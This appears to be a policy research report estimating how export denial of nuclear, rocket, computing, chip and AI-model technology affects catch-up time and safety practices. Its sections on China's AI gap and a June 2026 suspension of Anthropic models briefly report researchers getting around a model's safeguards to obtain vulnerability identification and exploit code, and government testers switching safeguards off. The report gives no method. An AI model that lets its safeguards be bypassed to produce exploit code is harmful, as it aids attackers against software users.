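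Scholars disagree about how much of this CoCom caused. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, judged the computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations", because there were few known cases of a target country secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union got much of what it wanted anyway. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were hunting for foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that they had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade.

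These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because spies could carry chips and designs out in a bag, while supercomputers were large, came from only a few companies, and needed the maker's help to install.

Even buying technology legally could achieve little for the Soviet Union. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory. The factory had the capacity to make 180 million bits in its first 18 months but made fewer than eight million, which the CIA blamed on poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. Nearly all the reasons the CIA gave for the wider Soviet lag were also domestic, including central planning, secrecy, production quotas and officials' fear of what citizens might do with computers. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* draws a similar conclusion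 from Soviet archives, which show institutions competing over the restricted machines that did arrive.

CoCom therefore accounts for only part of the gap. Even Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort and had reason to rate the controls highly, estimated in 1978 only that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years.

The Soviet Union is also awkward to code, because it did build working computers. *High-Performance Computing*, an article by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, describes how Soviet users made up for weak machines with better algorithms. Its Russian contributors considered this very successful for high-priority work, but the CIA expected all other users to face shortages. If a substitute counts only when it does what imports would have done for the whole economy, the Soviet Union went 42 years without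 one, from 1949 to its collapse in 1991.

### Three programs that stopped under pressure

South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly on nuclear weapons while under American protection. South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Washington pressed both governments from 1975, the French deal fell through in January 1976, and Seoul shelved its main weapons effort by the end of that year. The United States made Taiwan close down sensitive work in 1977, but the Taiwanese program ended only in 1988, after a senior scientist there who had been informing the CIA left for America.

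Neither case is a pure test of denial. Both governments relied on the United States for defense and reactor fuel, so they could have lost far more than a plant by carrying on. Dalton credits a mixture of international institutions, security alliances and American laws, and calls the results "remarkably effective", with a few exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan. China has no alliance with the United States, so the threat of losing one would not apply to it.

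Argentina's Condor II was a ballistic missile meant to carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometers. Egypt and Iraq helped fund it, and European companies supplied much of the technology. The MTCR, which began in April 1987, covered the Condor because its intended range was well over the regime's limit. ORF's *India in the Missile Technology Control Regime* explains that the founders based their limits on the weight of early nuclear weapons. Foreign suppliers and money became scarce. In 1991 President Carlos Menem's government, which faced an economic crisis and wanted better relations with Washington, canceled the missile before it worked.

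The same regime restricted India's engine program and Argentina's missile program. India funded another two decades of work, while Argentina stopped after four years. The main difference was probably how much each government wanted the technology, so coders use the coding sheet to record dated evidence of this from before the denial.

### Counting the programs that never succeeded

The four successes that meet the rule for admission are PARAM (4 years), China's bomb (5), Britain's bomb (6) and India's engine (21). Three of them came within ten years, so a forecaster who remembers only these four would put the chance of success within ten years at 75 percent and the median time at 5.5 years.

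Both figures are too optimistic because of selection bias. A program that never succeeded has no completion time, so the average excludes it, even though its failure is evidence that the task was hard.

A program that failed might have succeeded with more time. The Condor's engineers had four years under the MTCR, and nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with ten. Statisticians call such a case censored. They count it as "no success yet" for the years it lasted, then drop it from the calculation. The censored cases here are South Korea (about 2 years), the Condor (4), Taiwan (11) and Soviet computing (42).

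The standard way to combine finished and unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier method. At each success, the forecaster counts the programs still trying, n, and multiplies the share without a substitute by (1 − 1/n):

| Years since denial | Success | Programs still trying (n) | Share still without a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PARAM | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 5 | China's bomb | 5 | 86% × 4/5 = 69% |
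| 6 | Britain's bomb | 4 | 69% × 3/4 = 51% |
| 21 | India's engine | 2 | 51% × 1/2 = 26% |

South Korea drops out before the first success, which leaves seven programs at year 4. PARAM's success and the Condor's cancellation then leave five. The chance of success within ten years falls from 75 percent to 49 percent, and the median time rises from 5.5 years to 21.

For some questions 49 percent is still too high, because the method assumes that the programs that stopped would have done about as well as those that kept going. That is reasonable for a program still running on the day of the forecast, but doubtful for South Korea, Taiwan and Argentina, whose governments gave up partly because of the pressure the forecaster is trying to study. If giving up counts as a final result, three of the eight programs succeeded within ten years, or 38 percent. So a forecaster might start from 49 percent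 for a program its government will certainly keep funding, and from 38 percent for one it could abandon.

With only eight cases, a single coding decision can change the result a lot. Leaving out Soviet computing, because it is unclear what would count as a substitute, raises the result from 49 to 58 percent.

The list also leaves out programs that never began. In Bleek's count, 14 countries explored nuclear weapons without launching a program, and the prospect of denial may have discouraged some of them. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, intelligence analysts and outside specialists long doubted that anyone could contain the spread of nuclear weapons, perhaps because an advancing program is much easier to notice than one that nobody starts.

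### More effort or earlier capability

Catch-up times show how long denied programs took to gain a capability, but not whether they would have been faster with access. If denial makes a government spend more, it has raised effort, but it has backfired on capability only if the program gains the capability sooner than it would have with continued access.

India's engine shows how much the two claims can differ. India made a real effort, with almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 going to developing the rocket, according to FlightGlobal. But before the denial, ISRO had estimated that building the engine on its own would take about 15 years, and that importing the technology would cut this to six. Six years from the January 1991 contract would have been early 1997.

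Space projects run late, so the plan needs a correction. Working without the transfer took 20.5 years from the Russian notice instead of 15, about 1.37 times as long. With the same overrun, the six-year plan would have taken

6 × 1.37 ≈ 8.2 years

and India would have had its own engine in 1999. It got one in 2014, so the denial cost it roughly 15 years. India has made a similar complaint itself. When it applied to join the MTCR, it said that staying outside had hurt its space program, according to Arms Control Association's *India’s Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails*.

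China's bomb program supports the same conclusion. If the Soviet Union had supplied a sample bomb in 1959, China would have had one five years before its 1964 test. *Spreading Temptation*, a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, also finds that help makes recipients more likely to seek the bomb and eventually to get it. Even training scientists has this effect. However, governments that already want a bomb may be keener to sign such agreements, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is.

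The best argument on the other side is that access to foreign technology can reduce a program's effort to develop its own. In the 1970s ISRO dropped its early work on a cryogenic engine and bought French technology for a different engine. In *Frontline*'s view, India would have had a cryogenic engine much sooner if ISRO had continued that work. Soviet chemical plants became so dependent on imported equipment that, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, one group of managers made a British supplier explain which way to turn a valve and how many times.

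PARAM is the most likely case of D coming before A, at least for the ability to design a supercomputer at home. If India had been able to buy Crays freely, it would have had much less reason to set up C-DAC. Access would still have given India more raw computing power. Years later, its nuclear research center had its own parallel machines but still wanted a Cray for high-speed jobs. In Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, worried that Indian laboratories would neglect their own development as soon as they got a Cray, and that the United States would then refuse them the next model.

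When denial does buy time, the amount depends partly on the open market. Goodman and colleagues compared the computing power that important military tasks needed with the power of machines that had become too common to control. In mid-1995 the uncontrollable level was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), and they expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. One group of military research tasks started at around 7,000 Mtops, so a ban in 1995 would have delayed those tasks by about two years, however well officials enforced it.

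The US government relaxed its controls in 1996, partly because of that study. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors, later objected that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. If the auditors were right, the ban could have delayed catch-up by more than two years.

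## Estimating the effect of today's chip and model controls on capability

The nuclear, rocket and computing cases show how long programs took when they were denied foreign help, but they have no comparison group. We can't observe how long India's engine program would have taken with Russian help. Economists partly get around this problem by studying trade disruptions that hit some regions, industries or firms much harder than others. The less affected ones show roughly what would have happened without the disruption.

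### Blocked trade with a comparison group

In November 1806 Napoleon closed his empire to British goods. Smugglers kept bringing in British cotton yarn, but the war pushed their routes from the northern ports toward the Mediterranean, so northern France gained much more protection from British competition than the south. Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) found that better-protected départements (French administrative districts) added more mechanized spinning capacity. A département at the 75th percentile of protection added more capacity per head than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average département's capacity per head when the blockade ended. The protected places still had more spinning decades later.

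The blockade kept out a finished product, and French workshops could already copy the British machines that made it. American controls similarly give Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, a protected home market by keeping Nvidia's best chips away from Chinese customers. But the United States and its allies also withhold the manufacturing equipment and memory that Huawei needs, a much tighter constraint than the French spinners faced. The study is good evidence that protection raises domestic output, but weaker evidence that Huawei's output will be good enough.

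Hanlon's case is closer to the position of Chinese model developers. The American Civil War cut off most of Britain's usual cotton from 1861 to 1865, and the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to process. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), W. Walker Hanlon found that British patents for machines that dealt with these faults surged compared with patents for other technologies. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell at first. It then climbed back to its prewar level, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful, because the new machines had made it more useful.

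Engineers who get more out of weak chips are doing the same thing. But the Lancashire mills ran short of cotton for years and laid off huge numbers of workers. India could also ship more cotton when the price rose, whereas Chinese factories can't quickly make more advanced chips.

In a more recent example, around 2010 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that innovation and exports then surged in the industries outside China that depended most on these metals. But substitution should be harder in AI, because most products need only small amounts of rare earths, while a frontier developer spends much of its budget on chips.

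*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under American export controls with other American companies. The affected suppliers lost about 2.5 percent of their stock market value, or $130 billion in total, and their profits, employment and bank lending fell. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, so more customers lost access than the law required. This finding transfers well to AI, because chip suppliers have the same reasons to be cautious. But the study measured effects on suppliers, so it does not show whether the customers they lost found good substitutes or none at all.

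These studies mostly measure effort and output. None tracks how far the blocked country's best technology trailed the leader's, which is needed to forecast catch-up.

### Signs that China is finding substitutes

The first chip controls, in October 2022, limited how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links, and sold it to Chinese customers until the United States barred those sales a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code so that the chips could keep calculating while data crossed the slow links.

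This is an example of Hanlon's mechanism in AI. But DeepSeek used American chips that it could buy legally at the time, so while V3 shows that Chinese engineers can adapt to a worse chip, it doesn't show that they can do without Nvidia.

Evidence about Huawei's chips has improved since then. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* described how Chinese companies had adapted to scarce hardware, for example by processing many users' requests together. At that time, DeepSeek generated most of its models' output on Western chips, and using Huawei's had delayed its next model. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek was reporting that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

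Training a model is harder than running one because it ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can stop the whole run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips were just beginning to power training runs. In the most ambitious example, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already train a model with as many parameters as Mistral's Large 4.

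Software remains a weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

### Signs that the controls still bind

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch estimated that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

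A percentage is hard to use in a forecast about time, but this one can be converted. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the lag is

7 × log₂(1 / 0.07) ≈ 27 months

The historical record leads to the same answer. The world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 27 months before the November 2026 estimate for Horinger. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028, almost three-quarters more than in November 2026. The world's largest site had passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years.

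The fourteenfold gap is for one site, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Epoch AI's 2025 survey of more than 500 systems, put the gap between total American and Chinese computing power at fivefold. Chinese developers still have the Nvidia chips they bought earlier, and they could rent more abroad with fewer obstacles before the November 2026 rule on remote access. The purchased chips will matter less as they age, and rented ones will matter less if the new rule works.

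New production depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's lead in the total computing power of the chips each company can make:

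2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would cut its disadvantage by more than half in two years but still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei mainly plans to improve its chips by stacking the circuits vertically, and the first Ascend chip to use that design is due in 2030.

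Allowing American chip exports could close the gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so that shipment would equal roughly 37 Horingers. The article argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch's separate estimates support its comparison.

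### The gap in models, measured by Kimi K3

The hardware gap is more than two years at the largest sites, but the best Chinese models trail by much less. One measure of the model gap is the July 2026 test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test advanced models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well below the leading American models on cyber tasks but above GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on such tasks.

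On the simulated corporate network, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. The gap was wider in a separate test with 41 software flaws, where the American models reached the most severe level of attack in about half the cases and K3 never did.

The comparison is less direct because the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do. Ordinary users would have met a less capable version. K3's overall cyber score rests on that one test of 41 flaws, which leaves a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no active defenders, so getting through it does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

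The result was also soon out of date. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the test of software flaws, and three weeks later GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. Z.ai ran that test itself, but its figure for GLM-5.2 matched the governments', which makes the new one more credible. Clark (2026) likewise reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found the cyber gap between open-weight and closed models shrinking in 2026. The leading models kept improving too, so forecasters should use a recent comparison rather than July's.

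Developers with so much less hardware stay this close partly through efficient training and partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, concludes in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek "almost certainly" used distillation to close much of the distance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness on the hardest tasks. That would make sense if the rarest skills seldom appear in the answers a developer can collect.

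If distillation matters this much, cutting off access to American models would slow Chinese developers by closing a route that chip controls leave open, since a developer with few chips can still learn from a model it can query. But a developer that learns mainly this way needs a leader to copy, so it can get close to the leader more easily than it can overtake it.

### The June 2026 suspension

The only large test so far of denying access to models affected American allies as much as China. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

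On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of the company's models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

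The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, withholding this skill gained no time against China, because a Chinese model already had it. This does not apply to Mythos 5's stronger skills, which Anthropic says the bypass did not expose.

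The directive relied on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown points out that it treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. A forecaster who expects further suspensions has to consider whether courts will uphold this reading or Congress will write the power into law.

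The Commerce Department first eased the controls on June 26, for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter removed the license requirement for named organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

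The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. The approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

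The suspension therefore kept Fable 5 from the general public for 19 days, far too short a time to set back any national program directly. If it changed anyone's capability, it did so by changing what governments and companies chose to build afterward.

### What governments did because of it

Many politicians presented the suspension as proof that their country needed its own AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former French prime minister, a British minister and several members of the European Parliament making this argument. But most of the money they pointed to was already planned before the suspension.

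The European Union had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the directive. The package covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, and aims to triple data center capacity within five to seven years. It targets €422 billion in total investment over a decade, though the European Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. The suspension gave the Commission a new argument for the package. According to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026), the Commission called the episode another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty and asked that such measures not discriminate against partners.

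Canada launched its AI for All strategy on June 4. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* describes a $2.3 billion plan that includes a national supercomputer and treated dependence on foreign cloud providers as a weakness even before the Anthropic suspension. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that ten days after the launch, Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the suspension as an example of the risk, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and urged countries to "build out and diversify".

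Britain is a better test, because members of the House of Lords pressed the government for something new four days after the directive. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of that debate, a minister cited £1.6 billion of investment in sovereign AI that the government had already announced. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a national model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to consult her department and write back.

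A group of British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock also announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" that month, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A coalition of that size probably took more than a few weeks to form. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* notes that British MPs were already worried about relying on American technology.

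The case for a real change is strongest in **France**. In the week after the directive, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced more AI funding, and France's domestic intelligence agency decided to end its contract with the American data company Palantir. French Tech Journal's *La Machine #81* puts the funding at €655 million and presents it as a response to the suspension. However, Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* links the support to France 2030, an existing investment program, and the announcement coincided with a major technology trade show. Officials can't design a program of that size in a week, though the suspension may have increased the sum or brought the announcement forward.

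The responses clearly caused by the suspension were attempts to regain access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a newspaper report that the British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump put the chances of getting one at zero. French President Emmanuel Macron used the G7 summit on June 17 to explore access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

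| Where | Response | Date in 2026 | Did the suspension cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Technological Sovereignty Package | June 3 | No |
| Canada | AI for All strategy | June 4 | No |
| Britain | £1.6 billion for sovereign AI | Announced before the June 16 debate | No |
| Britain | Reported request for an exemption | June 13–14 | Yes |
| France | Talks on access through trusted partners | June 17 | Yes |
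| France | €655 million for AI | Week after the directive | Perhaps in part |
| France | End of the Palantir contract | Week after the directive | Perhaps in part |

Mistral gained a lot of attention, and Nolan reports that it was in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why his company was in an interesting position. But according to The Next Web, he conceded that "we do not yet own the best language models". More customers and money could help Mistral narrow the gap over several years.

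Any new spending will probably lag the shock, because budgets for 2027 are the first that ministers could have written from scratch after June. If those budgets exceed the plans published before June 12, and similar countries that rely less on American models have no such increase, the case that denial backfires will be much stronger.

### The missing counterfactual

The effect of denying China chips and models is the difference between the date it reaches a capability and the date it would have reached it with access, and only the first date can be observed.

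Comparing China before and after October 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after they began. Investment in language models then rose sharply worldwide, and Chinese companies would have spent far more on AI even without the controls. The Chinese government had also wanted domestic chips for years. Huawei launched its first Ascend processors before 2020, so a forecaster can't attribute the whole Ascend line to the 2022 controls.

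No other country is a good proxy for a China with free access to chips. The French company Mistral has that access, but it draws on a different pool of engineers and investors, and it could study the Chinese models that came out before Large 4.

The controls may also have changed how fast the leader advances. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that it cannot send to China goes to another buyer, often an American developer, so the controls can widen the gap even if they don't slow China. They could also slow the leader if lost Chinese sales leave American suppliers with less to spend on research, as the losses that Crosignani and colleagues found would suggest. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking when a Chinese model will reach a fixed test score instead of how far China will be behind the leader.

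### Estimates by type of program

A rough calculation can still limit the range for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the computing power behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If denial reduces the computing power for a developer's largest training run by a factor of f, and nothing makes up for the loss, the delay is

delay in months = 12 × ln(f) / ln(4.1)

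| Reduction in computing power (f) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 4 times | 12 months |
| 14 times | 22 months |

The last row attributes the whole gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 to the controls, which is too high because American companies also spend more and would probably have the largest sites anyway. A factor of two to four seems more reasonable and gives a delay of six to twelve months. Efficient training and distillation might recover up to half of that, so the lower end falls to three months. Lowering it further, to zero, is sensible because there is no counterfactual to check the estimate against.

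The same approach works for a program that spends more because it fears a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for the cost of leading-edge training was growth of two to three and a half times a year. If fear of another suspension raised a program's budget by 25 percent, it could afford a given training run earlier by

12 × ln(1.25) / ln(3.5) ≈ 2 months to 12 × ln(1.25) / ln(2) ≈ 4 months

The evidence from June does not yet show an increase that large, so four months is a generous upper limit.

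These are judgments built on thin evidence, and each range should have about an 80 percent chance of containing the true effect:

| Type of program | Effect of denial on when it reaches a given capability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China, by the end of 2028 | 0 to 12 months later | Too few advanced chips, partly offset by efficiency and distillation |
| China, by the end of 2035 | 12 months later to 12 months earlier | Protection may by then have produced a competitive chip industry |
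| Programs that need licenses for American chips, such as the UAE's, by the end of 2028 | 0 to 6 months later | Licensing delays new data centers, and few substitutes are available |
| Allied programs that fear a cutoff, such as France's, by the end of 2028 | 0 to 4 months earlier | Extra money and customers, with little actual loss of access |
| Programs that adapt open-weight models, by the end of 2028 | 0 to 3 months later | Nobody can recall published weights, but slower Chinese developers would release weaker ones |

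The range implies about a one in ten chance that the controls will have sped up China's progress by 2028, and the same chance that they will have set it back by more than a year. A speedup would become more likely if Chinese companies trained a leading model entirely on domestic chips before 2028. A delay of more than a year would become more likely if the November 2026 rule cut off most rented computing and American developers found a way to stop distillation.

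## Estimating the effect of denial on safety practices

Estimating whether chip and model controls make a program's developers less careful requires different historical cases from estimating how long the controls delay the program. The catch-up cases show when a bomb or an engine first worked, but not how safely anyone ran it. Reactors, airliners and large rockets are more useful for studying safety, because their accidents are hard to hide and foreigners often get to inspect them.

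### How safety norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the spread of an international norm into three stages. First, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments join, a "norm cascade" follows, in which others adopt it quickly, often without any pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers, or think well of themselves. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage followed this pattern, with twenty states adopting it between 1848 and 1930 and some 48 more in the next twenty years.

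A norm cascade rarely starts before a third of states have joined, but Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can say in advance when one will. Some states are also critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were arguably critical to the land mine ban because they produced land mines. By that test, China is critical to frontier safety norms, unlike Switzerland.

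The same article suggests that when a government explains why it is breaking a norm, it shows that it recognizes the norm. The United States would not have felt it had to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea if it hadn't recognized the norm against them. Similarly, an AI developer that gives reasons for skipping a test has probably moved further toward accepting a norm of testing than one that never mentions testing.

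Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread*, objects that this kind of account treats the receiving country as a pupil. In his theory of localization, local people choose a foreign idea, cut out the parts that don't fit and attach the rest to something they already believe. They are most likely to do this when their existing rules are respected but can't handle a new problem, which a crisis can expose. The idea also needs credible local advocates who aren't seen as "stooges" of outsiders. For example, Soviet supporters of a purely defensive military posture presented it as a revival of a defensive tradition in Soviet history so that it wouldn't look borrowed from the West.

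Experts often carry the ideas across borders. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) describes "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to them when a problem is too technical to judge alone. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits one such American community with a key role in the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union came to share that understanding while the United States was denying it computers, so a country can adopt ideas from a rival that is denying it technology. But Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve.

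These theories imply different harms from denial. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, denial mainly reduces outside influence, because a government that has already lost the benefits of membership has less reason to seek approval. If Acharya is right, denial undermines safety advocates inside the denied country by making them look like agents of a hostile power.

### Four ways denial could weaken safety practices

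The simplest mechanism is **lost contact**. Engineers learn a lot from visits, shared projects and conversations about near misses that nobody writes up. A cutoff may end these exchanges along with the sales.

Denial can also make a safety norm look like a rival's tool. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts reports that many Chinese analysts doubted American safety proposals were about mutual security while Washington was tightening limits on chips. Some feared that joint testing would become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. The two governments' 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva had already gone badly for a similar reason. The Americans came to discuss misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation used the time to criticize American restrictions.

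Third, denial may **divert resources** from safety. A program racing to replace foreign parts has fewer good engineers for safety work, and its managers have a reason to delay fixing known faults.

Finally, a denied program has less to lose from exclusion. Suppliers can demand safe conduct from a customer by threatening to stop selling, but they can no longer make that threat once they have stopped.

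### Four reasons a denied program might adopt them anyway

A government has its own reason to fear accidents, since its citizens live closest to its reactors and under its flight paths. It may have domestic regulators with the power to enforce safety rules. Its companies may want to sell to foreign customers who require certificates and inspections. A denied program can also copy published methods without permission.

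Several of these forces can operate at once, so it helps to write down what we would expect from each before looking at the cases.

| Mechanism | What it predicts in a denied program |
|---|---|
| Lost contact | Repeats of accidents that engineers elsewhere know how to prevent |
| A rival's tool | Refusal of foreign inspection, but acceptance of similar checks by a neutral or domestic body |
| Diverted resources | Known faults left unrepaired while expansion continues |
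| Less to lose | Practices that pleased foreigners lapse soon after the cutoff |
| Fear of accidents | Reform after a bad accident, whatever the state of foreign relations |
| Domestic regulators | Good or bad practice depending on the regulator's independence |
| Foreign customers | Improvement in whatever customers check, and little elsewhere |
| Published methods | Written rules arrive on time, but skills that need training arrive late |

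### India's reactors after 1974

India's civil reactors are the longest-running example of denial. After India's 1974 nuclear test, foreign help for its program essentially stopped, and a new group of supplier states barred nuclear sales to India until 2008, according to The India Forum (2019). Canada, which had supplied the design for most of India's reactors, formally ended cooperation in May 1976.

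The program's worst accident came on March 31, 1993, at Narora in northern India. Two blades in a steam turbine snapped from metal fatigue, and the vibration broke pipes carrying hydrogen, which caught fire. The fire burned through four sets of power cables and blacked out the plant for 17 hours. Operators shut the reactor down within 39 seconds, but smoke then drove them out of the control room for almost 13 hours. The reactor still produced heat, so they used diesel fire pumps to cool it. The official event report, held by the Laka Foundation, records no release of radioactive material and a rating of 3 on the seven-level international scale.

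India had received both a private warning and a published lesson before the Narora fire, which suggests that lost contact was not the cause. Ramana and Kumar (2010), in *Safety First?*, a critical history of Indian nuclear accidents, explain that a foreign company warned India's turbine manufacturer in 1989 about cracking blades in similar machines. The manufacturer drew up a modified design and urged the reactor operator to install it, but the operator did nothing until months after the fire. The published lesson came from a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in the United States, which taught the whole industry to separate backup cables. Narora still started up 14 years later with all four sets in one duct and no fire barrier between them.

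A weak regulator explains more. India created its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983, but the board answered to a commission whose chairman also ran the department that owned the reactors. A. Gopalakrishnan, who led the board from 1993 to 1996, said in Outlook India's *Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real* that more than 95 percent of the members of the board's safety committees were the department's engineers. In 1995 his team listed 134 safety issues, and he said that an internal report had identified the same problems in 1979. Diverted resources would also explain why faults went unfixed for 16 years while India built more reactors, but the same thing happens in programs that faced no denial.

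The operator rejected this account in Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999), accusing Gopalakrishnan of making comments "not based solely on fact" to win changes in the law. The department also said that only 44 of the 134 items were still open. India has never had a catastrophic release, but Ramana and Kumar argue that this doesn't prove its reactors were safe.

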